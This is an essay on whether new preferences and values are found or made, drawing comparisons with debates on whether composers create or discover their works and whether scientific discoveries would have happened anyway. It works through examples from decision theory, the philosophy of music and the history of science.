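# Whether new preferences and values are found or made: creative and scientific discovery compared

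## What it means to say that a preference was found or made

People come to want and care about things they did not before, and philosophers and decision theorists disagree about what happens when they do. One view is that the person recognises a preference that was already there, much as a scientist makes a discovery. The other is that choosing, experience or reflection creates the preference, which makes the person more like an artist. Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose given what it wants and believes, has a well-developed account of how someone should respond to evidence, but a much less developed one of how wants themselves should change. The more changes in what people want are really responses to evidence, the more of them the first account can cover.

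The way people talk about a preference does not settle whether it was found or made. Suppose one person says "I discovered that I love the sea" and another says "I made a life around the sea". The first may have moved to the coast for a job, hated the wind for a year, and slowly come to love the water through sailing with friends. She need not have had any love of the sea, even an unnoticed one, when she arrived. The second may have been happiest near water since she was four, and have arranged her jobs, flats and holidays around a preference she never chose.

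Whether people call a preference found or made may depend on how they think about selves in general. In *To Discover or to Create*, Schlegel, Vess and Arndt (2012) found that among 311 college students, those who endorsed metaphors of self-discovery also tended to believe in a "true self". In *Thinking about Change in the Self and Others*, Bench, Schlegel and colleagues (2015) started from the hypothesis that people more readily see a change as a discovery when they approve of it, because they take the true self to be good. If that is right, someone who takes up sailing is more likely to say she discovered something about herself than someone who takes up gambling, even if both changes came about in the same way.

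A *preference* is a mental state of wanting one thing more than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to someone, compare one item with another, and concern what is worth doing or having rather than what is the case. Many economists have instead used the word for a pattern in someone's choices, with no claim about the mind behind it. That usage leaves little room for asking whether a person recognised a preference (found it) or brought it about (made it), so the question requires the mental sense.

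A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake and treats as a reason. Wanting the small flat by the harbour more than the large one inland is a preference; the sea, if she cares about it for its own sake and counts it as a reason to take the flat, is a value of hers. (Philosophers also use "value" for what is good whatever anyone's attitudes happen to be, which is a different thing.)

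A preference or value is *found* if it existed before the person recognised it. It is *made* if it first came to exist through the choosing, experience or reflection that seemed to reveal it. *Learning* is revising beliefs, on evidence, about something that does not depend on the revision. A sailor who reads a tide table learns when high water is, because the time of high water does not depend on her reading.

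### The lottery ticket

Finding a preference would be a kind of learning about oneself. But learning about other things also changes preferences, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Preference Change* (2023), the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli use a lottery example to distinguish them. A chooser is offered either of two tickets and has no preference between them. The chooser then learns that one is the winning ticket, and immediately prefers it.

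This new preference is *derived*, meaning that the chooser holds it because of another preference (for winning over not winning) and a belief (that the left ticket wins). A *fundamental* preference is one that none of the person's other preferences justifies or explains.

Two formulas describe what happened. One is expected utility. Give each outcome a number, its utility U, which is higher the more the chooser wants that outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

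EU(act) = P(state 1) × U(outcome in state 1) + P(state 2) × U(outcome in state 2) + …

A chooser who follows the theory prefers the act with the higher figure. The other formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E has come in:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

A hypothesis gains or loses according to how well it predicted the evidence. Revising probabilities in this way is *Bayesian updating*.

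Now put in numbers. The draw has taken place, 100,000 numbers were equally likely to win, and nobody has announced the result. The chooser has read 12345 on the left ticket and allows one chance in 100,000 of having misread it. Winning has a utility of 1,000,000 and not winning a utility of 0. Then the organisers announce 12345. Let H be "the left ticket wins" and E be "the winning number is 12345". Both had a probability of 0.00001. If the left ticket has won, the winning number is 12345 unless the chooser misread the ticket, so P(E given H) is 0.99999. The rule gives 0.99999 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.99999. (The opening and closing probabilities are Strohmaier and Messerli's own; the utilities are arbitrary.)

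| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the left ticket wins | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |
| Expected utility of taking the left ticket | 10 | 999,990 |
| Expected utility of taking the right ticket | 10 | at most 10 |
| Utility of winning | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Utility of not winning | 0 | 0 |

The preference between the tickets has changed enormously and the utilities of winning and not winning have not moved. Strohmaier and Messerli also state this formally, with a condition they take from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Let w and w′ be two complete ways the world might be, let v(w) be how desirable the chooser finds w before the news, and let v\*(w) be the same after it. Fundamental preferences stay fixed when, for every such pair,

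v\*(w) ≥ v\*(w′) if and only if v(w) ≥ v(w′).

News changes which worlds the chooser thinks likely, but not how the chooser ranks them. We would expect the ranking to stay fixed in the lottery case. Claiming that it stays fixed through every change means denying that fundamental preferences ever change, as the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker did in 1977.

One could also doubt that fundamental preferences exist. Bradley points out that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, and that nobody would want wealth or good looks if having them would provoke a murder. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that if every preference rested on a further one, the chain would have to go on forever or form a circle. A finite mind cannot store an endless chain, and a circle justifies nothing, as when someone prefers philosophy to finance because she prefers thought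 to money, and prefers thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance. In their example of a preference without further justification, a woman prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. Her happy childhood hours with a second-hand *Pippi Longstocking* may well have caused this preference, but they are not her reason for it.

### The letter

The difference between a cause and a ground matters most when the cause is information. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who has always been keen on social events and then learns from a letter that a loved one has died. The news is traumatic, and the person no longer wants company. As with the ticket, a preference changed after new information arrived.

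The chooser with the ticket can cite the announcement as a reason because, given the wish to win, it makes the left ticket the better pick. The bereaved person has no comparable reason, since "She has died, so dinner with my colleagues is worth less" does not follow from anything the person wanted before. If the person had gone out only to see her, it would follow, and the change would be derived. Bayesian updating can explain the new belief about the death, but not why that belief should end a liking for parties.

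Information can therefore cause a fundamental change in preference without justifying it, and such a change is not necessarily a case of learning. The bereaved person learned that someone had died, but the claim that they also learned something about parties, or about what they had cared about all along, needs separate support.

Some preferences are hard to classify as either found or made. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a rich man who has disliked luxury goods ever since a childhood of poverty. Brandt thought the man could overcome the aversion by telling himself, firmly and perhaps repeatedly, that his situation had changed. His critics reply that this depends on why the man still has the aversion. If he avoids luxuries because he thinks they will ruin him, and he wants to stay rich, then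 learning that he can afford them should end the aversion. But he may already know he can afford them and still not want them, and it isn't obvious that this is irrational. In that case, a preference that began as a derived one has become fundamental, so knowing how a preference started does not tell us what it is based on now.

### Four questions that separate finding from making

Four questions help to sort such cases. They are a way of ordering the matter, not a test that philosophers have agreed on.

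- Was there a fact beforehand?
- Would independent seekers agree?
- Could the result be mistaken?
- Could someone have stated the answer in advance, as one hypothesis among others?

For the winning ticket the answer is yes four times over. For preferences the answers are less tidy, and they can come apart.

One question is whether there was already a fact about what the person preferred. People often have gaps in their preferences: someone looking at two flats may be unable to say which she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these gaps by how they could close. Some can close in only one way, typically because the person already has a complete ranking and can discover it by introspection, observation or inference. Others can close in several ways, and which ranking will result is not settled beforehand. Still others may never close, as when someone cannot say whether the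 loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. An undecided person may not be able to tell which kind of gap she has. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that reasons have no weights beforehand and that a person gives them weights in deciding. If he was right, gaps that could close in several ways are common.

When scientists working independently reach the same result, their agreement, or *convergence*, is good evidence that they found a fact that was already there. Convergence is weaker evidence that a preference was found, because the same cause can create the same preference in many people. Heroin, for example, gives many of its users much the same craving, and none of them had that craving before they took it. It is also unclear who would count as independent seekers of one person's preference. The best candidates are probably the same person taking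 different routes. If she would have come to love the sea whether through sailing, painting or a job in the docks, that is some evidence that she found the preference rather than made it.

Philosophers often contrast beliefs and desires by their *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is supposed to get the world to match it, so a mismatch is a fault only in the belief. But a person's belief about her own desires is an ordinary belief and can be wrong. She may say after one sunny week that she loves the sea, then realize in February that she loved being on holiday. Her mistake shows that there is now a fact about what she loves, but not that this fact existed before that week.

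The last question matters because Bayes' rule starts from P(H), the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and someone who has never thought of H has no such probability to start from. Yet an answer may have existed before anyone could state it. A child raised far inland who has never heard of the sea might be the kind of person who would love it on sight. (Much of the disagreement depends on whether this is already a preference or only a readiness to form one.) Conversely, the woman with the two flats can list both possible answers today, but there may be no fact yet about which is true.

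### Being learning and being modelled as learning

A change that a theorist can model as learning is not necessarily learning. Strohmaier and Messerli's example of applying to a university shows why. An applicant gives a 0.4 chance to getting in, a utility of 20 to making the effort and getting in, and a utility of −10 to making the effort for nothing. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2 and staying at home has 0, so she applies. Suppose that a year later she doesn't. Perhaps she now puts her chances at 0.3, which lowers the expected utility of applying to −1. Or perhaps she thinks her chances are the same but cares less about a degree, so that getting in has a utility of only 10 and applying has an expected utility of −2. An observer who sees only that she applied one year and not the next could explain her behavior either way. In the first case her beliefs changed,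 and she learned something if evidence changed them, whereas in the second she came to want a degree less.

An ingenious theorist can often find a story of the first kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether such stories exist for every change of preference, since models in which only beliefs change have to obey fairly strict constraints. Even when there is such a story, it may not be true of the person. A theorist could say that the reader of the letter had always preferred company when happy and solitude when grieving, and has only learned which condition they are in. This would fit the evenings out before the letter and the evenings at home after it. But the reader may never have had any preference about grief, and the fit is no evidence that they did.

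## A composer writes a sonata: whether works of art are created or discovered

Comparing a change of preference with the making of an artwork only helps if artists really do make their works. It is hard to doubt that painters do. Constable's *The Haywain* is a particular canvas with paint on it, and no such object existed until he painted it. A sonata doesn't seem to be a particular physical object, since two pianists can play it in different cities on the same evening, and burning the composer's manuscript would not destroy it. Philosophers of music disagree about what sort of thing a sonata is, and some conclude that no composer has ever created one.

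### Three claims that cannot all be true

Each of these claims is plausible taken alone, but any two of them rule out the third:

1. Composers create musical works.
2. Musical works are abstract structures.
3. Nobody can create an abstract structure.

Most people accept without argument that composers create their works. Vaughan Williams wrote his Oboe Concerto in 1944, and it would be odd to say the concerto already existed in 1066.

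The case for the second starts from the repeatability of music. Dodd (2008), in *Musical Works*, points out that a perfect copy of *The Haywain* is a different painting, whereas a performance of the concerto is an occurrence of the concerto itself. He then rules out several things a concerto might be. If it were the composer's manuscript, someone could lose it. If it were a tune in Vaughan Williams's head, nobody else could listen to it. If it were the set of its performances, it could not have had one more performance than it did, because a set with an extra member is a different set. Reicher, in *What Is It to Compose a Musical Work?*, adds that all the sonatas nobody has ever played would then be the same sonata, since there is only one empty set. Dodd thinks the best remaining candidate is a *type*, a general pattern that can have many instances, or *tokens*. The word "refrigerator" is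 a type, and each written occurrence of it is a token. A sonata would be a type of sound-event, with its performances as tokens.

The third claim depends on what types are. For Dodd, a type is defined by the condition that something must meet to be one of its tokens. In *Works of Music* (2007), he argues that such conditions have no beginning. His example is being a son of Abraham Lincoln. Nobody in 1066 could have had this property or wondered who did, but what it takes to be a son of Lincoln was the same then as in 1845. The same goes for what a sequence of sounds must be like to count as a performance of a given sonata. If that condition has always existed, so has the type. Philosophers who think that a type exists only while it has tokens, or only while it could have them, will not accept the argument.

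### Composers as discoverers

Peter Kivy and Dodd give up the claim that composers create musical works. Reicher pictures their view, a form of Platonism, as an endless archive with a music department that holds every possible note, chord, melody and sonata. The composer roves through it looking for something interesting or beautiful. Sixteen equal notes, each taken from the twelve pitches of an octave, can alone form 12¹⁶ melodies, or about 185 quadrillion. Someone who tried one a second would need nearly six billion years to hear them all.

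Reicher thinks composing is closer to discovering a chess move or a mathematical proof than to discovering an island. A mariner can doubt whether there is an island over the horizon, but on the Platonist view there is no doubt that a sonata exists, because all sonatas do.

Composers may object that composing does not feel like discovery. Reicher answers by separating two senses of "create". In the ontological sense, to create a thing at a certain time is to bring it into being, so it did not exist immediately before. In the psychological sense, "create" only describes what goes on in the person's mind. Two composers who have never met could each create the same sonata psychologically, but the later one could not bring it into being, because it already existed. Introspection cannot settle whether a composer also created the sonata ontologically. Kivy made much the same point when he observed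 that bright ideas just pop into people's heads, whether we later call them creations or discoveries. Introspection is no better a guide to preferences, since a person can feel that she has always wanted something she only began to want an hour ago.

A more serious complaint is that Platonism diminishes composers' achievement. Jerrold Levinson, the leading opponent of the view, thinks we revere composers partly because we believe they bring new things into existence. Dodd replies that composing is "creative discovery". Bach probably imagined several endings for a piece and picked one, and picking well took originality and skill, as finding a proof does.

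Dodd seems to be right about credit. Brainard argues in *What is Creativity?* that creativity belongs primarily to processes, and that the result has to be new to the person but not to the world. A child who works out for herself that the baseball player went to jail because he stole second base has been creative, even though the joke is old. Brainard also discusses a comparison from the philosopher Berys Gaut, who counts the chess computer Deep Blue as uncreative because it searched the possible moves mechanically and took the one with the highest expected value. Garry Kasparov chose from the same legal moves and played creatively. If this is the right way to give credit, a composer deserves no less of it for choosing among options that already existed.

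But this only shows that Platonists can praise composers, not that Platonism is true. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* complains that Dodd is selective about which ordinary beliefs he accepts. Dodd takes it as given that people can listen to musical works, and uses this against his rivals, yet he dismisses as a folk theory the equally ordinary belief that composers create works.

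It is also unclear what the composer has discovered. A mathematician discovers that a particular string of formulas, out of all the possible ones, is a proof. If it contains an invalid step, she was wrong. The possible sonatas include tedious ones as well as good ones, so picking one out is no achievement. The composer would have to discover that this one is worth playing. A theory of types does not settle whether that was already a fact before anyone cared for such music.

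### A structure as somebody's work

Levinson wants to keep the idea that musical works are types while allowing composers to create them. In *What a Musical Work Is* (1980), he argues that a sonata is more than a pattern of sounds. Brahms's second piano sonata, from 1852, shows the influence of Liszt. If Beethoven had written exactly the same notes decades earlier, his sonata could not have been influenced by Liszt, and it would have been visionary. If one thing has a feature that another lacks, they are two different things. So the two sonatas would have been different works with the same sound structure, and neither could be identical with that structure.

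Levinson's proposal is that a work is

S-as-indicated-by-A-at-t,

where S is a structure of sounds together with the instruments that are to make them, A is the composer, t is the time of composition, and to indicate a structure is to pick it out in the act of composing. Vaughan Williams's concerto is a certain structure for oboe and strings as indicated by Vaughan Williams in 1944. The bare structure may be eternal, but Levinson thinks the work began when the composer indicated it. He gives the Ford Thunderbird and the Lincoln penny as other examples of indicated structures.

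The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ontology of music* favours a view of this kind, and treats the fact that nobody can create a pure sound structure as a grave problem for the alternative. A Platonist will answer that this is the point in dispute. Dodd also replies to the argument from Beethoven and Brahms that being influenced by Liszt is a feature of what Brahms achieved, not of the sonata. He adds that a listener who heard a quality people claim to hear, such as being disturbing, in one work but missed it in the other would have to be mishearing something, and no such mistake can be identified when the two sound exactly alike. The reviewer doubts that this settles the matter, because what people hear in music depends partly on what they know, and Dodd himself allows that training lets a listener hear more.

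Even if works are indicated structures, they may not have a beginning. Levinson assumes that a type exists at a given time only if it could have tokens at that time. Nobody could have performed the structure-as-indicated-by-Brahms-in-1852 before Brahms indicated it, so on that assumption the sonata began to exist in 1852. Dodd rejects the assumption for the reason he gave about Lincoln's sons. He argues that the conditions for being a performance of Brahms's sonata were the same in 1066, even though nobody could have given one then.

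Dodd also quotes an objection from the philosopher Stefano Predelli. If you show me the tallest building on campus, you do not create a new object, the building-as-shown-by-you, so Predelli asks why indicating a structure should be any different. Dodd thinks that any answer is likely to be ad hoc, but there may be a better one. Showing someone a building places no demands on anyone. When Brahms wrote down certain notes as a sonata, he set a standard for other people, and from then on a pianist who played F natural where he had written F sharp was playing a wrong note. This does not prove that a new object came into existence, since the standard might just be a new rule about an old structure, but the standard itself did not exist before 1852.

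An indicated structure also has a person and a date among its constituents, which makes it look like an event. Events happen only once, but pianists can play a sonata many times. A defender can say that indicated structures are a category of their own, neither types nor events, but then the theory of types no longer explains how a sonata can have many performances. Dilworth, in *Reforming Indicated Type Theories*, finds it plausible that composers create works by indicating sounds in a historical setting, but considers the idea indefensible in its current form. He would drop types and treat indication as a way of interpreting concrete sounds.

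### Denying that works are abstract, or that they exist

Predelli, in *Has the Ontology of Music Rested on a Mistake?*, points out that most parties to the debate have assumed that a musical work is some kind of abstract object. If that assumption is wrong, composers can create works even if nobody can create an abstract structure.

Guy Rohrbaugh proposes that a sonata is a historical particular. Like a person or a town, it has a lifespan, and it depends on its scores, performances and traces in memory. This fits the way musicians talk about a composer revising a sonata, or about how it might have ended differently. A type can't be revised or have ended differently, so on Dodd's account a composer who seems to revise a sonata is really composing one item after another until he takes himself to be finished. But Rohrbaugh has to explain how a particular can have occurrences in two cities at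 once. *Structural Universals, Types and Musical Works* discusses another proposal, by the philosopher Fisher, who identifies works with structural universals (roughly, properties with an internal arrangement) and holds that this explains how works can be repeatable and still begin and cease to exist.

Others identify the work with what the composer did. Gregory Currie takes it to be a type of action, that of discovering a certain sound structure by a certain route, while David Davies takes it to be the composer's own unrepeatable action. Dodd objects that nobody can play a route of discovery on an oboe, and that an audience today cannot hear something Vaughan Williams did in 1944.

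Finally, one can deny that musical works exist. On this view, there are only scores, performances, intentions and practices, and "the sonata" is a convenient way of referring to them. The question of whether the composer created or discovered the sonata then no longer arises, though the composer certainly still made a manuscript and may have started a tradition of playing from it.

All of these positions have problems, and I doubt that choosing between them would teach us much about what an artist does while working. A Platonist and a follower of Levinson can watch a composer cross out bars and agree about everything they see.

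### Working without a target

In *The Principles of Art* (1938), R. G. Collingwood contrasted art with craft. A joiner decides what table to make before starting, chooses the means to make it, and gives a new form to some wood. Collingwood held that making a work of art, as such, requires none of this. Artists work deliberately and responsibly, and know what they are doing, but they do not know in advance what will come of it. They start with an emotion they have not yet expressed. At first they are aware only of feeling something, and they learn what it is by expressing it. So Collingwood's artist creates the work and, in doing so, finds out about a feeling that was already there.

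Vincent Tomas argued in *Creativity in Art* (1958) that an artist doesn't know exactly what he will create before he creates it. A rifleman knows before he fires what he is aiming at and what would count as hitting it, but the artist has no such target. If a composer could foresee the sonata note for note, he would already have composed it and would only have to write it out.

Tomas's argument is sound, but it does not separate making from finding. The early Polynesian navigators, whom Brainard uses as an example of successful exploration, did not know which islands they would reach, but the islands already existed. Scientists, too, often start work without knowing what the result will be. Brainard accepts Gaut's principle that nobody who is being creative can know precisely, in advance, both the end and the means. This covers the mathematician who knows the theorem but lacks a proof, as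 well as the composer who has neither the sonata nor a way to reach it. Ignorance of the result is therefore common to art and science. To tell making from finding, we need to know whether anything already settled what the result should be.

In *On the Creation of Art* (1965), Monroe Beardsley asked what determines how a work develops, and whether creative work follows a normal pattern beneath the differences between artists. It starts with what he calls the inceptive element, which might be a phrase, a rhythm or a mood. In his view, the unfinished work itself then guides the artist, rather than a prior emotion or a foreseen goal. At each stage the artist can perceive its qualities and defects, and these suggest what to do next.

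Suppose a composer starts with a restless four-bar phrase that stops on an unresolved chord. She can resolve the chord at once or keep the listener waiting. If she waits a page, a one-bar resolution will sound abrupt, so she has to write a longer one. The longer resolution may call for a quiet second theme, which she must later bring back in the home key, a problem she did not have when she wrote the first phrase. Each solution created the next problem, and a different choice at bar five would have led to different problems and probably a different sonata.

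### The rejected draft

Composers cross out a passage because it is wrong, not merely because they feel like a change. If there is nothing for the composer to get right, it is hard to see how the passage could be wrong.

Beethoven's "Waldstein" sonata originally had a long slow movement. According to his pupil Ferdinand Ries, a friend told Beethoven that the sonata was too long and got a sharp rebuke, but on reflection Beethoven agreed. He replaced the slow movement with a short introduction to the finale and published the original movement separately. It is now known as the *Andante favori*.

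Platonism, the view that the finished sonata was there all along, does not explain why Beethoven rejected the version with the long slow movement and kept the one he published. On this view, both versions are types that have existed for equally long, so a Platonist has to explain his choice by something other than their existence.

Collingwood can say that a draft is wrong when it fails to express what the artist felt. This gives the composer something to be mistaken about, and it makes rejecting a draft like rejecting wrong names while trying to remember the right one, which people can do before they are able to say the name. Tomas similarly said that an artist who goes wrong feels a kick, and that the kick comes from an inspiration that is already there. But an unexpressed emotion may not be definite in the way a forgotten name is. If Beethoven's feeling was vague enough to fit both versions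 of the "Waldstein", it cannot be what made one of them wrong. And if it became definite only as he worked, it was not there beforehand for a draft to match.

On Beardsley's account, the slow movement was wrong for this sonata, given the other movements. This fits the case well, because Beethoven evidently saw nothing wrong with the slow movement itself. It also explains how a composer can make mistakes without having a target, since the standard develops along with the work. But the movements Beethoven had already written did not determine the solution, since he could have kept the slow movement and shortened the finale. A misfit between two passages shows that something has to change, but often not what.

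A composer also brings a trained ear and existing tastes to the work, and can test passages against them without having a blueprint. Similarly, a shopper who can't describe the coat she wants may still correctly reject the wrong ones. This is probably a large part of what happens when artists reject drafts. Because the composer's test existed before the sonata, she discovers whether a passage satisfies her when she applies it. But many different sonatas could pass the same test, and her ear may change while she works, so that by the last movement she is listening for something she wouldn't have cared about at the start.

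These explanations can all be true of one composer at the same time, but they differ in how much was settled before she began. A definite emotion might settle nearly everything and the opening bars less, while a general liking for well-made sonatas would settle very little.

### Choosing from what was already there

Even if composers can only find sonatas because every possible sonata has always existed, the same argument does not show that people can only find their preferences. A woman choosing between five flats could rank them, leaving out ties, in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If Dodd is right about types, all 120 orders are eternal. But a preference, as a mental state, begins at some time in a particular person. So she can make a new preference by selecting an order that has always existed.

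But selecting something can also be a way of finding it. A hotel guest who tries ten keys until one opens her door selects from a fixed set, and she finds the right key because the lock already determined which one it was. Whether a chooser finds or makes a preference depends on whether something about her already determined it. If the woman has long cared most about being near the sea and second most about quiet, these priorities may already determine the whole order. If they determine nothing, she makes whichever order she settles on.

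Most people are probably somewhere between the two. What she already cares about might rule out all but two of the 120 orders, and those two might differ only in which of the two harbour flats she ranks first. She would then find that she prefers either harbour flat to the three inland ones, and make the preference between the harbour flats when she decides.

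## The double helix and Shakespeare's plays: whether someone else would have done it

Many people think that different scientists would arrive at the same discovery because only one answer is correct, and that art does not work this way. On this view, if James Watson and Francis Crick had not worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, someone else would have, but if Shakespeare had died in infancy, nobody would have written *Timon of Athens*. If this view is right, we might be able to tell whether something was found or made by asking whether another person would have arrived at it.

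### Newton's steps and Homer's ideas

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), held that Newton could make every step from the first elements of geometry to his greatest discoveries plain to everyone, but that Homer could not show how his ideas had come together, because he did not know. Kant therefore reserved the word "genius" for artists. He thought the greatest inventor in science differs only in degree from the most laborious apprentice, whereas an artist's gift dies with the artist and later artists have only the works to learn from.

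Kant was writing about what people can teach, which differs from what others would have discovered on their own. A student who follows Newton's proofs has not shown that she, or anyone else, would have thought of them. Kant's comparison of Newton with Homer is also uneven, since Newton's proofs justify his results and do not record how he found them. Scientists can know as little as Homer did about how their ideas came to them. In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who felt his ideas rise in crowds and collide until pairs interlocked.

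Newton had a way of showing other people that he was right, which Homer lacked. This helps explain why scientists who reach the same result tend to stick with it, but it doesn't guarantee that a second person will ever reach it.

### Chargaff's remark and Stent's reply

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements of DNA had given Watson and Crick one of their clues, made the stronger claim in his 1968 review of Watson's memoir *The Double Helix* (reprinted by IWP Books, 2022). He wrote that *Timon* needed Shakespeare and *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* needed Picasso, but that very few scientific achievements need a particular scientist: "What A does today, B or C or D could surely do tomorrow." (*Timon* is an odd example, because many scholars now think Thomas Middleton wrote part of it.) Chargaff thought this explained the haste he saw on nearly every page of the memoir, in which Watson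 races Linus Pauling for the Nobel Prize. A scientist has reason to race only if he expects someone else to make the same discovery. Crick was modest about his own part at least once. *The Evangelist of Molecular Biology*, in The New Atlantis, reports his remark that he and Watson had not made DNA, but that it had made them.

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent suspected at first that Chargaff only wanted to belittle the discovery, but most of the scientific friends and colleagues he asked agreed with Chargaff. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), Stent replied that they were not comparing like with like. A scientific paper and a play each have a wording and a content, so we should compare wording with wording and content with content.

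Nobody else would have written either Watson and Crick's paper or *Timon of Athens* word for word.

Stent admits that other people would eventually have described the structure of DNA. But other people had also told Timon's story, which Shakespeare took from a collection by William Painter, who had used Plutarch and Lucian. If the play matters for its insight into how injury can turn a generous man into a hater of mankind, Stent asks how anyone can be sure that no other dramatist would have supplied it. If the reply is that nobody else would have done it so exquisitely, he says the same of Watson and Crick. He thinks that without them the structure would have been worked out gradually, over months or years. One scientist would have seen that there were two strands, another that hydrogen bonds held them together, and others which bases pair, with several wrong models published along the way.

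Stent is right that Chargaff compared a whole play with only the content of a paper. He is less convincing about the play's content. His example of the same insight in a different story is *King Lear*, which Shakespeare also wrote. A better example might be Molière's *The Misanthrope*, from 1666, which is also about a man disgusted with mankind. Nobody thinks Shakespeare got there before Molière, because Molière wrote a different play, and we have reason to keep both. By contrast, a second laboratory that found the double helix in 1955 would have had little to add.

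Stent himself concedes that art resists paraphrase. "DNA is a double-strand, self-complementary helix" gives the essence of the discovery, whereas a one-sentence summary of *Timon* is a platitude. This concession seriously weakens his case, because if a play loses most of its content when reworded, a dramatist who used other words would not have supplied the same content. Dixon (1973) similarly objects in *The creative element* that Stent does not separate what scientists discover from how they discover it. Watson and Crick's route to the double helix may have been as personal as any artist's, but their result describes part of the natural world.

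The simplest objection comes from the musicologist Leonard Meyer, who said that DNA had its structure before anyone formulated a theory of it. Stent denies this in *Meaning in Art and Science* (1985), arguing that "the DNA molecule" is an abstraction which biochemists created by attending to some phenomena and ignoring others, and that it exists only in minds and books. Biochemists certainly created the concept, but if the molecule existed only in minds and books, it is hard to see what Pauling and his colleague Robert Corey got wrong when they proposed a model with three chains. Watson and Crick pointed out that the negatively charged phosphates at the centre of that model would repel each other, and they called their own structure unproved until someone had checked it against better data.

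### How alike two results have to be

Whether two people have reached the same result depends on how much detail we include in describing it. *Timon* has had several authors if we describe it only as "a play about a man who comes to hate mankind", while no scientific discovery has ever had two discoverers if we describe it down to the last notebook entry. Stent uses this point against the standard examples of independent discovery, which he says are rarely identical when historians look closely. Newton and Leibniz, for example, used different notation for the calculus and thought about it differently.

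For the calculus, though, we have a principled reason to ignore the differences, because each version gives the same slope for a given curve and a mathematician can translate one version into the other. No one can translate one tragedy into another in this way.

Simonton thinks that scientific work is more constrained than artistic work, and the structure of DNA is an example. A model had to fit the rules of chemical bonding and the X-ray photographs, and account for why certain bases always occur in nearly equal amounts. Very few structures could do all this. A tragedy has to meet demands too, but a great many different tragedies could meet them, so two good dramatists are unlikely to write the same one.

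### Discoveries with more than one discoverer

Different people often make the same discovery independently. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* mentions the familiar examples of Darwin and Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who submitted patent applications for the telephone at nearly the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Merton (1963) noted that over a century and a half, historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly observed that independent discovery is common.

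The sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery that several people make independently a *multiple*, and one that only one person makes a *singleton*. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He proposed that singletons needed a special explanation, reversing the natural view that they are normal and multiples are coincidences.

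Part of Merton's evidence came from work that others could not have copied. Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished when he died in 1810, and later scientists discovered the same things independently. If he had published, those scientists would have read his results instead of repeating the work, and the findings would now seem to have had only one discoverer. Merton also counted at least 32 discoveries by Lord Kelvin that other scientists had made too. He concluded that a genius does alone what many lesser scientists would otherwise have done between them.

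The phrase "in principle" makes Merton's claim hard to check. When a discovery has only one discoverer, he can say that its publication stopped everyone else from making it. Sometimes this is plainly true, as with DNA, where we know who the rivals were. But if there is no record of anyone else working on the problem, the claim that someone would have solved it is a guess. According to *Multiple Discovery* (2026), some critics complain that thinking of science in terms of multiples leaves singletons unexplained.

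### A thousand apples

In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed that chance alone could produce a list much like Merton's. He compared scientists to 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up and grab an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples, which represent possible discoveries. Some apples will have one hand on them, some several, and some none.

The Poisson distribution, which *Tales of Statisticians* traces to lectures published in 1837, describes what happens when there are very many chances for an event and each is very unlikely to succeed. If each apple gets μ hands on average, the probability that a given apple gets exactly k hands is

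P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! counted as 1. With as many men as apples, μ is 1. Then P(0) and P(1) are both e^(−1), or about 0.37, so about 0.26 of the apples have two or more hands on them. Merton had studied 264 multiples, and by coincidence the model predicts 264 among 1,000 apples.

| Number of independent discoverers | Predicted per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's multiples |
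| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The fit is good except at the bottom. Of the 1,000 apples, 632 are picked, and 264 of those (about 42%) have more than one picker. A historian who saw only the picked apples would find many multiples and might well conclude that every apple was bound to be picked, even though 368 are still on the tree.

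Suppose discoveries were close to inevitable, so that each possible one had a 99% chance of being made by somebody. Then e^(−μ), the chance that nobody makes it, would be 0.01, and μ would be about 4.6. P(3) ÷ P(2) is μ ÷ 3, so there should be about one and a half times as many discoveries with three discoverers as with two. But Merton found 179 with two and 51 with three.

This does not prove that a third of all possible discoveries go unmade. Unlike the men in the orchard, who can't see each other, scientists read journals, and most of them stop working on a problem once someone publishes the answer. That would keep the number of triple discoveries low even if every discovery were certain to happen. Simonton, who argued that chance explains the pattern of multiples better than the idea that a discovery's time has come, tried more elaborate models in which scientists tell each other about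 successes and failures. These models predicted the same mix of doubles, triples and so on, but gave different figures for how many discoveries nobody makes. So we can't work out from a list of multiples, however long, how much science would have gone undiscovered.

How long people keep looking also matters. If scientists keep trying and find a certain result once a decade on average, the chance that nobody has found it after fifty years is e^(−5), or less than 1%. Several groups were working on DNA in the early 1950s and were unlikely to all give up, so Chargaff was probably right about the double helix. But if only one person ever thought a question worth asking, it may be false that someone else would have answered it.

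### What agreement is evidence of

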